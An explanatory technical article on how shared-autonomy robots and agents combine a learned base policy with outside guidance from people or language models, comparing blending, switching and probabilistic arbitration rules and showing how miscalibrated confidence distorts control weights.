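# Blending a Learned Policy with Outside Guidance When the Guidance Is Miscalibrated

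## The two sources of action and the meaning of calibration

Many robots and software agents have two sources for their next action. One is a base policy, a rule learned in advance from demonstrations or trial and error that maps observations to actions. The other is guidance, any outside input meant to change that action, such as a push on a joystick, a spoken command, or advice from a language model. The sources sometimes conflict, so the system needs a rule, called the arbitration, for how much each one determines the executed action. Roboticists call it shared autonomy when a person and an assisting algorithm control one machine together, and policy steering when guidance changes what a trained policy does at run time without changing its parameters.

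A popular arbitration method gives more control to the more confident source. This works as long as confidence tracks how often the source is right. Otherwise, an overconfident source can get more control than its record justifies.

### A cup and two bins

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, trained a Franka robot arm to pick up a green cup and put it in one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty". Their task is the running example here. The base policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. It learned from 100 demonstrations covering both bins. The network takes in camera images and the arm's position but no text, so information about which bin the user wants has to come from outside the policy.

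The outside input in this system comes from a verifier, a model that scores or selects among actions the base policy proposes. The policy proposes ten movement sequences, a second network predicts what the cameras would show after each, and a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) describes the predicted outcomes. The verifier, also a vision-language model, picks the description that best fits the instruction or selects "none of the above". A person with a joystick could take the verifier's place. Either guide may be wrong. For example, the person's hand might slip, or the verifier might match "put it with the others" to the clean bin when the other items are dirty.

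Let w be the guidance weight, the share of the executed action that comes from the guidance. In the simplest arrangement,

executed action = w × guidance + (1 − w) × base policy's action,

so at w = 0 the arm ignores its guide and at w = 1 the guide has taken over. Other formulas exist, and a verifier that picks one proposal averages nothing, but the same question of who prevails comes up in all of them.

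Most papers call the share α, but they disagree on whose share it is, so comparing weights across papers requires checking the formula in each. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) uses α for the share of the person steering the arm. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses it for the robot's share and caps it at 0.8. An α of 0.8 therefore gives the person 80% of the control in the first paper and 20% in the second. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses α for the person's share, so α = w. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people correct a pretrained policy and α is the policy's share, so α = 1 − w. In *LLaPipe* (2025), a language model advises an agent that builds data-preparation pipelines, and α is the language model's share, so α = w. The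 meaning of β also varies. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses it for the robot's share, while *Situational Confidence Assistance* uses it for how well a known goal explains the person's movements.

The problem has become more pressing because both sources have changed. In 2021, Jonnavittula and Losey could still describe the usual shared-autonomy robot as starting with a fixed list of possible goals. The base policy is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes images and a text instruction and outputs movements. These networks tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Zhou and colleagues had thirteen people use a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The VLA alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering without help succeeded in 34.5%. When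 the VLA ran by itself but gave the person full control (w = 1) whenever they moved the controls, success rose to 77.4%.

Guides, meanwhile, are increasingly general-purpose models. The verifier on the cup task was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone who picks up a model like this as a guide will usually find no published figure for how far to trust its confidence: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, went through the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none of them. (They offer this as an illustration and not a full survey.)

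### Ten pieces of advice

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the predictions are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, which requires that, for every confidence level p, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. Out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Overconfidence means that stated confidence is higher than the actual frequency of being right.

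Suppose the guide names a bin on ten occasions, each time with a stated confidence of 95%, and is right on six of them. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Random guessing between two bins would be right about five times, so the guide is barely better than chance. Ten cases is a small sample, but bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap. If the cases are independent, a guide that really was right 95% of the time would get six or fewer right in about one in a thousand such runs.

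Two formulas turn this sort of gap into a score. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N cases into bands of similar stated confidence (the papers call these "bins", a word already taken here) and averages the gap in each band, weighted by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of cases in band m, acc is the fraction of them that were right, and conf is their average stated confidence. All ten cases fall in one band, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35.

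The Brier score looks at each case separately. With pᵢ for the stated confidence and yᵢ equal to 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong,

BS = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Each of the six right answers scores 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of the four wrong ones scores 0.95² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.3625. A guide that always stated 50% would have scored 0.25, whatever its advice. Always stating 60% would have scored 0.24. The difference between 0.3625 and 0.24 is 0.1225, the square of the 0.35 gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This difference is due to overconfidence alone, since the advice is the same in both cases.

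Suppose someone repairs the guide by relabelling every 95% as 60%. Its calibration error falls to zero, but it is no more useful for deciding which advice to follow, because the four bad suggestions carry the same label as the six good ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this case, a constant 0.6 that is right 60% of the time, to show that perfect calibration can coexist with no discrimination. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. An arbitration rule that copied the repaired confidence into w would set w = 0.6 on all ten occasions.

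The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table compares four guides that each give six right and four wrong answers. It counts ties as half a win and uses ten equal bands for the ECE.

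| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five cases (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right cases, 89% on the four wrong ones | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 |

The guide in the last row has an average stated confidence of 95%, so it is as overconfident overall as the guide in the first row, and its Brier score is worse than that of a guide that always says 50%. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could follow its advice when its confidence is above 95%, ignore it when its confidence is below 95%, and make no mistakes on these ten cases. Its only problem is the confidence values it states, so relabelling them would fix it. Relabelling cannot do the same for a guide that always says 95%, because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* notes, any rescaling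 that keeps the order of the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bands. Suppose a guide states 90% confidence on five cases and gets two right, then states 30% on five others and gets four right. It is right more often when it is less confident. With ten bands the ECE is 0.5, but with a single wide band the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy every time, whereas the Brier score is at its best only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. A paper that reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that its guide's confidence can separate good advice from bad.

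Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values, which measure discrimination, for language models answering factual questions. Most were between 0.70 and 0.85, which puts the 80%/40% guide at the bottom of the realistic range. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. These figures are at best a rough indication of how a robot's guide would perform, because factual questions are very different from tasks with cups and bins.

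### Overconfident is different from inaccurate

A guide's accuracy does not determine whether it is overconfident. A guide that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is overconfident by nine points, while one that is right only 60% of the time is not overconfident if it reports 60% confidence. Guo and colleagues found that, on a standard set of images, a small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A much deeper modern network classified more of the images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

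A confidence-weighted arbitration rule tends to give a weak but calibrated source little weight, which limits the damage it can do. An overconfident source gets more weight than its accuracy justifies. Improving its accuracy may not fix this, because its stated confidence may rise too.

### Two directions of error

If the arm is already carrying the cup to the correct bin, the guide names the other bin with 95% confidence, and w follows stated confidence, then bad advice overrides a good policy. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, built a system with this weakness. A language model advises an agent that is learning to navigate a small grid world, and w is one minus the entropy of the advice, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible actions. They warn that low uncertainty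 does not guarantee good advice. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sets the weight in nearly the same way. Neither formula uses the policy's own record, so a confidently wrong model would override even a policy that had mastered the task.

On the cup task, Yuan and colleagues found that an uncalibrated verifier raised the base policy's success rate by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear ("can you move it to the dirty bin?"), but by only 15 when they were ambiguous ("move the cup to a bin"). They attribute the smaller gain to the verifier's overconfidence. There were 20 trials of each kind, so the gains amount to nine and three extra successes. Their explanation is plausible, but I would not attribute the whole difference to overconfidence, because an ambiguous instruction does not specify the right bin. Without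 clarification, the verifier can choose the wrong one even if its stated confidence is low.

An overconfident policy, or an overconfident estimate of what the user wants, can also override good guidance. Suppose the person steers the cup towards a drying rack, but the robot's list of possible goals contains only the two bins. The movement doesn't fit either bin well. But if it is a hundred times more likely for someone heading to the clean bin than for someone heading to the dirty one, and the two bins started out equally likely, the robot gives the clean bin a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. The estimate is this high because the probabilities have to add up to one over the goals on the list, and the rack is not on it. This problem, where the true goal is missing from the set of possibilities the agent considers, is called misspecification.

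Zurek and colleagues reproduced the effect on a simulated arm. The guidance they gave it was a path straight to a goal outside its set of known goals. The arm's estimated probability for one of the known goals quickly went to 1. Under a rule that ties control to this estimate, the person's share w went to 0, so the rule discarded all of the guidance even though it was perfect.

Even with a complete list of goals, a robot can become so confident in one goal that the user can't steer it to another. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) simulated users who first moved towards one coffee cup and then changed their minds. Both cups were on the robot's list of goals, but once its confidence in the first was high, the joystick no longer produced movements towards the second. The later the users changed their minds, the harder it was to switch. An extra training term, which rewarded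 the system for keeping inputs that could change its estimate of the goal, let users switch cups.

A policy can get too much control even when the blend uses no confidence estimate. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues split control evenly, fixing w at 0.5 whenever the person was steering. Success was 44.0%, the same as for people steering alone, whereas a rule that shifted control to the person when the two sources pointed in different directions reached 75.0%. One of the tasks needed a long movement directly opposite to the VLA's, which an even split largely cancels out. On the real arm, the same split raised success from 34.5% for people alone to 64.3%, so half the control was not always too much for a policy that succeeded 8.3% of the time by itself.

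## Rules for combining two sources

The simplest arbitration rule is the weighted average, and an even split is the case where both weights are equal. Most of the alternatives exist because the weighted average does some things badly.

### Averaging the actions

Linear blending is the weighted average from the cup task, w × guidance + (1 − w) × base policy's action. If the policy moves the cup left at 10 cm per second and the guide moves it right at the same speed, w = 0.8 sends it right at 6 cm per second. At w = 0.5, it doesn't move sideways. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, called the formula a de facto standard in shared control and said many builders of smart wheelchairs use it. It is appealing because it needs only the two commands and the weight w.

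Trautman objects that averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a bottle stands between the arm and the clean bin. The policy would carry the cup past the bottle 12 cm to the left, and the guide would carry it past 12 cm to the right. Both routes end at the correct bin. If the cup needs 8 cm of clearance, it hits the bottle for every w between 1/6 and 5/6.

Better confidence estimates do not help here. Suppose each source assigns 99% confidence to its route being safe and is right 99% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. Weighting them by confidence gives w = 0.5. The averaged path follows neither route, so neither confidence value applies to it, and it aims the cup at the centre of the bottle.

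The safe weights lie near 0 and 1. Trautman points out that at these weights the robot either overrides a safe choice by the user or gives the user no real help. He also proves, more generally, that if either source has more than one plausible course of action, the average of the two sources' top choices is in general not the best trade-off between safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. The paper contains no experiments, so how often this happens in practice remains unknown from this work.

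A fixed weight that works in one situation may also fail in another. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) simulated a robot that followed a demonstrated path while a simulated operator pushed it away from an obstacle. The largest robot share that still avoided a collision was 0.1 with the obstacle in one place and 0.6 with it in another, so the operator needed a weight w of at least 0.9 in the first case but only 0.4 in the second.

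### Weighting by agreement

One alternative to a fixed weight is to let w depend on how much the two sources disagree at each moment. Zhou and colleagues do this in SAPS with the angle θ between the person's movement and the VLA's. Rewritten for the guidance weight, their formula is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(6 cos θ))

When both movements point the same way, w is about 0.002 and the VLA keeps control. When they are at right angles, w is 0.5, and when they are opposite, it is about 0.998. The gripper has a separate rule that favours closing, so either source can start a grasp.

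They compared this rule with an even split and with takeover, which sets w = 1 whenever the person moves the controls. An expert operator used all three on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction. The times in the table are averages over successful attempts.

| Method | Success | Time | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
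| VLA alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Operator alone | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |
| Even split | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Agreement | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |

The expert hardly needed the VLA to succeed, but using it saved time and effort. Even the crudest rule, an even split, did well for the expert. It did far worse for the user-study participants, so the operator's skill probably matters a good deal.

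The pattern was similar on a real arm that had to move a marker, close a drawer and open a cabinet. The VLA alone averaged 26.7% success over the three tasks, the even split 93.3%, the agreement rule 98.3% and the expert alone 100%. Human input also helped a policy that was already good. On CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the VLA alone completed 91.3% of the subtasks it attempted, and the agreement rule raised this to 94.9% with human input on 13.7% of steps. The share of five-subtask sequences completed in full rose from 63.3% to 76.7%.

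Suppose the arm is carrying the cup to the wrong bin and the person pushes it back towards the correct bin. The movements are opposed, so w goes to 0.998 and the correction succeeds. But if the policy is right and the person's hand slips the opposite way, the angle is the same and so is w. The angle between two movements can't show which one is correct. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a measure of the policy's confidence, but the formula doesn't include the VLA's own certainty.

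The agreement rule therefore follows the guide whenever the guide and the policy directly conflict. This protects the user from an overconfident policy, but it also lets an overconfident guide override a good one. This is often reasonable when the guide is a person, since people steering the real arm alone did much better than the VLA. Deferring to a language model in the same way would require separate evidence.

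The formula also ignores speed. Someone who pushes in the VLA's direction but more gently, to slow the cup before it touches the bin, gets about 0.2% of the control. When the two movements are at right angles, the rule splits control evenly, which brings back the problem of the bottle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a blend can hit an obstacle if the policy steers left around it while the user steers right. The user can escape by pulling straight back against the policy, which brings w close to 1.

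### Switching

Takeover avoids the dangerous middle because w is never anything but 0 or 1:

w = 1 if a trigger condition holds, and w = 0 otherwise.

The cup then passes the bottle on one side or the other, provided control doesn't switch between the sources partway round. The difficulty is now in choosing what triggers a switch. In SAPS the trigger is any movement of the controls above a tiny threshold, so an accidental movement gets as much control as a deliberate correction. The same trigger would be useless if the guidance came from a model that issued a command at every step, because the base policy would never be in control.

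Maeda tested a version called alternated blending, in which the robot's planned movement pauses while the user steers and then continues from wherever the user left the arm. Neither this version nor a continuous one hit the obstacle in his simulation, and neither needed a weight. In trials with 11 people and a simulated mobile robot, performance was comparable to that under direct control, often with over 60% less human intervention.

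Switching control to the person moves the arm but does not necessarily change the policy's goal. If the policy was heading for the wrong bin and the person lets go too early, the arm may turn back toward that bin. Maeda's system addresses this by estimating which object the user wants from the direction the hand is pointing, so it again depends on a good estimate of the goal.

### Mixing and multiplying probabilities

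Averaging uses one action from each source, but the diffusion policy on the cup task can produce many movements. A rule that keeps the probabilities of all these movements can avoid the bottle without giving one source full control.

The simplest such rule mixes the two distributions:

p(a) = w × p_guide(a) + (1 − w) × p_policy(a)

The robot then draws an action from the mixture or takes the most probable one. Suppose the policy puts 70% on the clean bin and 30% on the dirty one, while the guide puts 95% on the dirty bin. With w = 0.5, the dirty bin gets 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%. In the bottle example, the mixture has one peak to the left of the bottle, one to the right and almost no probability between them. The robot has to keep to its choice for a while, because if it drew a new action at every step, it could swerve from side to side and still hit the bottle.

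Trautman uses a mixture to handle uncertainty about what the operator intends. His method samples many possible intentions, computes the planner's distribution for each, weights each distribution by the intention's probability, and executes the most probable path in the resulting mixture.

The other option is to multiply. Here the command u counts as a noisy measurement of the action the user wants, and Bayes' rule combines it with the policy:

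p(a | u) ∝ p_policy(a) × p(u | a)

The second factor is how likely the command would be if the user wanted action a. With the same numbers as before, a user who wants the dirty bin is 19 times as likely to give the command as one who wants the clean bin (0.95 against 0.05). The products are 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the dirty bin and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the clean one. Rescaling them to add up to one gives the dirty bin 89%.

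So the same disagreement gives 62.5% under one rule and 89% under the other. In a mixture, w limits how far the guide can move the result. A product has no such limit, so a source that assigns an option zero probability rules it out, whatever probability the other source assigns. Multiplication therefore depends more on each source being well calibrated.

Linear blending turns out to be a special case of multiplication. Trautman shows that if both factors are bell curves with a single peak, the most probable action is a weighted average with

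w = σ²_policy / (σ²_policy + σ²_command)

where σ² is the variance, a measure of how spread out each curve is. This gives w a definite meaning. The guide gets more control when its command is precise compared with the policy's distribution, and a guide that understates its own variance gets more than it should.

The two rules diverge when the policy has more than one peak. Suppose the policy gives a 60% probability to passing the bottle 12 cm to the left and 40% to passing it 12 cm to the right, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The user steers 9 cm to the right, and the system assumes a standard deviation of 5 cm for the command. Multiplication raises the probability of the right-hand route to 99.9% and sends the cup 11.6 cm to the right of the bottle. An even linear blend of the command and the policy's preferred route would send the cup 1.5 cm to the left, where it would hit the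 bottle.

Trautman also objects to systems that use the joystick to guess the user's goal, plan a route to that goal, and then average the route with the joystick movement, because they count the same command twice. He notes that adjusting the weights might correct for this, but that it's unclear how to do so in a statistically sound way.

### Conditioning a frozen VLA on a joystick command

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, applied the multiplication rule to π0.5, a VLA that produces movements by flow matching, which refines random noise much as a diffusion policy does. Assistron leaves the network's parameters frozen and works as follows:

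1. The VLA takes in the camera images, the arm's state and a spoken instruction that software has turned into text. Its distribution over the next sequence of actions serves as the prior, p_policy(a).
2. The system converts the joystick movement into joint velocities and repeats them over the whole sequence. The result is the command u.
3. It treats u as a measurement of the intended actions with bell-shaped noise of variance σ_u².
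4. As the network moves from noise (t = 0) to a finished movement (t = 1), the system repeatedly estimates where the movement will end up. Call this estimate â.
5. At each step it adds a push from â towards u, and the network continues from the adjusted position.

For a single joint, the push is

push = ((1 − t) / t) × (u − â) / (r² + σ_u²), where r² = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²)

The term r² is the remaining uncertainty about the finished movement, and it shrinks to zero as t approaches 1. The term σ_u² sets the level of trust in the user. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, the push is 1.67 times the gap between u and â if σ_u² is 0.1, but only about 0.1 times the gap if σ_u² is 10. A small σ_u² therefore acts like a large w. The derivation assumes a value for σ_u² rather than estimating it from how often the user's commands are right.

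Assistron is also a switching system, because it applies this push only during an intervention, and the VLA runs alone the rest of the time. An intervention starts when the user moves the joystick. It also starts when a detector on the wrist camera finds that contact is near and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, since many of the VLA's failures happen at that point. The detector classified 81.2% of test images correctly.

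Seventeen people without robot experience used the system to rearrange objects on a table. They had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. The VLA with spoken instructions alone completed 13.7% of these subtasks, and Assistron completed 91.3%. Direct joystick control completed 96.3% and was slightly faster than Assistron, at 305.9 seconds against 324.5.

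The benefit was less work for the user. Participants steered or spoke for 56.5% of the time with Assistron, and they rated it as significantly less demanding, mentally and physically. Song and colleagues say that it halves active control time. But if direct control means constant input, their averages imply about 183 seconds of active control with Assistron and 306 without it, a cut of about 40%. Participants trusted Assistron less than the joystick.

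A separate test on the grape-and-drawer task compared the method with linear blending. Conditioning the VLA on the command produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending or the joystick alone. It was also significantly faster than the joystick alone, but the paper reports no significant time saving over linear blending. Song and colleagues explain the difference in path length much as Trautman would, by saying that the VLA can produce several distinct movements and the one it happens to produce may conflict with the command.

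The method assumes that the user's correction is something the VLA might have done itself. If the VLA gives almost all its probability to the two bins, a user steering towards a drying rack would have to work against the prior unless σ_u² was very small. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and returning full control to the user. They also say that local corrections cannot reliably repair a serious misunderstanding of the instruction, although they sometimes do. In one trial, the user told the VLA to fetch the grape, but it hovered at the drawer. After the user pulled the arm away, the VLA went to the grape.

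### Choosing among proposals

The verifier on the cup task follows another rule, which selects one of the policy's n proposals:

a = the aᵢ with the highest score(aᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Nothing is averaged, so if every proposal avoids the bottle, the executed action does too. The guide can only choose among the policy's proposals, so its influence depends on how varied they are. If the policy goes to the dirty bin half the time, ten independent proposals will almost always include both bins. If it goes there 5% of the time, there's a 60% chance that all ten go to the clean bin, and even a perfect verifier could then do no better than reject them all.

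In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (2017), Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues used this kind of selection to apply Trautman's theory to a simulated wheelchair. A planner listed velocities that it had checked for collisions. The system multiplied each velocity's closeness to the user's command by the planner's rating of its direction, clearance and speed, then executed the one with the highest score. The researchers set the assumed noise in the command according to the input device, trusting a joystick completely and a sip-and-puff switch, which the user operates by breathing, least of all.

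Ten people drove the course with each device. With the sip-and-puff switch, they averaged 29.0 collisions without assistance, 9.4 with linear blending and 5.4 with selection. With switches mounted in a headrest, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2. Both kinds of assistance reduced collisions significantly with these two devices, and neither was clearly better.

That result supports Trautman's objection less strongly than the theory might suggest, probably because of two features of the test's design. Close to obstacles, where averaging is dangerous, the linear blend gave the planner nearly all the control, so it was almost a takeover rule. The planner also aimed for a point one metre away in the direction of the user's command, so the two sources would seldom have chosen opposite sides of an obstacle. However, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving*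 (2017) reports that the probabilistic method was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices.

### Planning for several goals at once

The other way to avoid committing to a single guess is to consider several possible goals at once. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, contrast blending, which combines two signals in parallel, with series methods. In these, the user's input helps determine the robot's action, and only that action reaches the motors. They note that series methods avoid the drawbacks of blending but require more computation and can leave users less comfortable.

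Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, provide the standard example. Their robot has a list of possible goals and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all of them:

a = the action that minimises Σ_g P(g) × Q_g(a)

Here P(g) is the probability that the user wants goal g, given the user's inputs so far. Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then completing goal g as well as possible, including a penalty for departing from the user's command. Planning exactly under this uncertainty is generally intractable. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by calculating costs as if the true goal would become known right after the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

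Suppose the two bins are 60 cm ahead of the arm, one 30 cm to the left and one 30 cm to the right, and cost is distance. If each goal has a probability of 50%, the sideways pulls cancel, leaving a forward pull 89% as strong as the pull toward a single known goal. Moving forward helps the user reach either bin. A system that first predicts one goal and then blends according to its confidence would give no help here, because its confidence would be zero.

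The estimate of P(g) uses only the user's inputs as evidence, not movement that the robot added. Otherwise, a robot that moved towards the clean bin could count its own movement as evidence that the user wanted the clean bin, and raise the probability of that goal with each step. Excluding the robot's movement doesn't help if the user's goal is missing from the list.

Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimization against predict-then-blend, which followed a 2013 formalism by Dragan and Srinivasa. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimization.

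The comparison depends partly on how the blending system measured confidence. It based confidence on distance and kept it at zero until the hand came within a set range of an object, so it gave no help at the start of a trial, when the other system was already helping. A better confidence measure might have reduced the difference in performance.

Participants tended to prefer blending, even though they recognised that hindsight optimization was faster. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. With ten people, the difference from neutral was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected participants to prefer the faster system. Participants felt more in control when blending, and one complained that hindsight optimization seemed to have a mind of its own. The recordings suggest a reason for these preferences. People who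 preferred blending often pushed against the assistance, while some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and made only small corrections.

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar split in a case study of one man with quadriplegia, an experienced robot operator who used an adapted controller. Their blending methods cut his task times by 16.9% in simulation and 15.5% on the real arm, compared with steering alone. His success rate rose in simulation and stayed the same on the arm, but he ranked steering alone first in both settings.

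## What a confidence weight measures

The formula for a weighted average is simple, but as Maeda notes, working out the weight is usually the hard part. Many systems derive the weight from "confidence", a word used for several different quantities. For the same movement, one of these can be high while another is low.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argued that a robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user. Their robot predicts which object the user is reaching for, plans a movement to that object, and linearly blends the movement with the user's input. The planned movement corresponds to the base policy, and it is useful only if the prediction is right.

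An earlier paper on the same work, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), describes a test of this idea. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their arms, which a camera system tracked. Two objects stood on a table, and the student always had to grasp the farther one. In half the trials, the researchers gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot treated the nearer object as the target, so it was wrong until the student's input came closer to the farther one. The researchers also varied the difficulty by placing the target either within easy reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed.

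The robot's confidence rose as it got closer to the predicted object. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but levelled off before reaching full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds (F(1,53) = 31.88, p < .001), a hard task added 22.9 (F(1,53) = 18.45, p < .001), and the aggressive mode added 19.4 (F(1,53) = 13.2, p = .001). Dragan and Srinivasa warn against concluding that timid help is better overall, because they had made the robot's prediction wrong in half the trials. Timid help was significantly faster when the prediction was wrong. When it was right, the two modes took about the same time on easy tasks, but every student was faster with aggressive help on hard ones.

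They estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time. Combined with the 19.4-second average difference, this implies that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the prediction was right and added about 48 seconds when it was wrong. A robot that is right 95% of the time would therefore save about 6 seconds per task by being aggressive. A robot with a stated confidence of 95% that is right only 60% of the time, like the guide in the ten-case example, would take about 14 seconds longer. These numbers are rough because the study had only eight participants, but they show why the accuracy behind the stated confidence matters so much.

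Students tended to prefer the mode that was faster for them (r = .66). On easy tasks where the prediction was correct, they were evenly split between the modes. Some chose the timid mode because they felt more in control, while others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they weren't in control.

In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) concluded from one study that the robot should take a smaller share of control when it is unsure of its prediction and a larger share when the task is hard for the user. It is hard to follow both recommendations with a single confidence value.

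### Distance to the goal and probability of the goal

The study measured confidence by distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. The reasoning is that a predicted goal becomes more likely to be the right one as it gets closer. What the formula actually tracks is proximity, so an object that happens to be on the way can fool it.

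Suppose D is 40 cm and the user is carrying the cup to a drying rack, passing 10 cm from the clean bin. The robot predicts the clean bin with a confidence of 0.75. If w is one minus confidence, the user's share drops to 0.25 just as the robot starts steering towards the wrong goal. Zurek and colleagues saw this on their simulated arm. The user's path to an unknown goal passed near a known one, and a robot using distance as its confidence took control and moved towards the known goal, so the user had to work against it.

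Distance also ignores where the user came from. A better prediction compares the user's path so far with the best path to each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that users move efficiently but with some noise, which gives

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour)

detour = cost of the path so far + lowest cost of finishing from here − lowest cost from the start

A goal becomes less probable if the user seems to be taking a long way round to it. This simplified version leaves out a correction for how sharply costs change around the best path.

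They applied both prediction methods to the recordings from their study. The path-based method identified the right object for significantly more of each movement (F(1,112) = 1020.95, p < .001). The test was biased towards the path-based method because the target was always the farther object, but they calculate that this method would still have done better if the nearer object had been the target equally often.

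A goal predictor's probabilities can be wrong even when the true goal is on its list. Suppose one bin is 30 cm straight ahead and another is 60 cm ahead on the same line. The user wants the near bin but has drifted 3 cm to the side after moving 20 cm forward. If cost is path length in centimetres, the detour is 0.66 cm for the near bin and 0.34 cm for the far one. If both bins started with equal probability, the far bin now gets 58% because its detour is smaller. Dragan and Srinivasa found this bias towards the farther goal in a thought experiment, and suggest correcting it by giving nearer goals a higher starting probability.

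The probability also depends on how the user moves, which the assistance can change. In the recordings, the right object was significantly harder to identify under aggressive help than under timid help (F(1,112) = 7.62, p < .01), because users moved less precisely when the robot did more of the work. Giving the robot a large share of control can therefore degrade the evidence it needs to check its prediction.

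Users can also make their movements easier to read. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee trained four novices to exaggerate their movements to the left or right, and scored the resulting predictions from −1 (certain and wrong) to 1 (certain and right). The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for four other novices using a simulated robot whose joints matched a person's. So two people who want the same object can produce different levels of confidence just because one signals more clearly.

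### The gap between the top two actions

Confidence can also describe a policy's preference among actions. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, built a robot that learns a task while also learning what a teacher's gestures mean. It ends up with two policies, one for the task and one for the gestures. For each it computes

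κ = probability of the best action − probability of the second-best action

and follows the policy with the larger κ. In terms of guidance weight, w is 1 if the gesture policy has the larger gap and 0 otherwise. The researchers took the measure from earlier work. It tracks how decisively a policy prefers its first choice, whereas entropy, which some language-model guides use, takes all the actions into account.

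κ can be misleadingly low when two good actions are nearly tied. Suppose the policy gives 48% to passing the bottle on the left, 47% to passing it on the right and 5% to going straight ahead. It puts 95% of its probability on safe routes, yet κ is only 0.01. A guide that gives 50% to straight ahead, 30% to left and 20% to right has a κ of 0.20. Because the guide's κ is higher, its preferred action is chosen and the cup hits the bottle.

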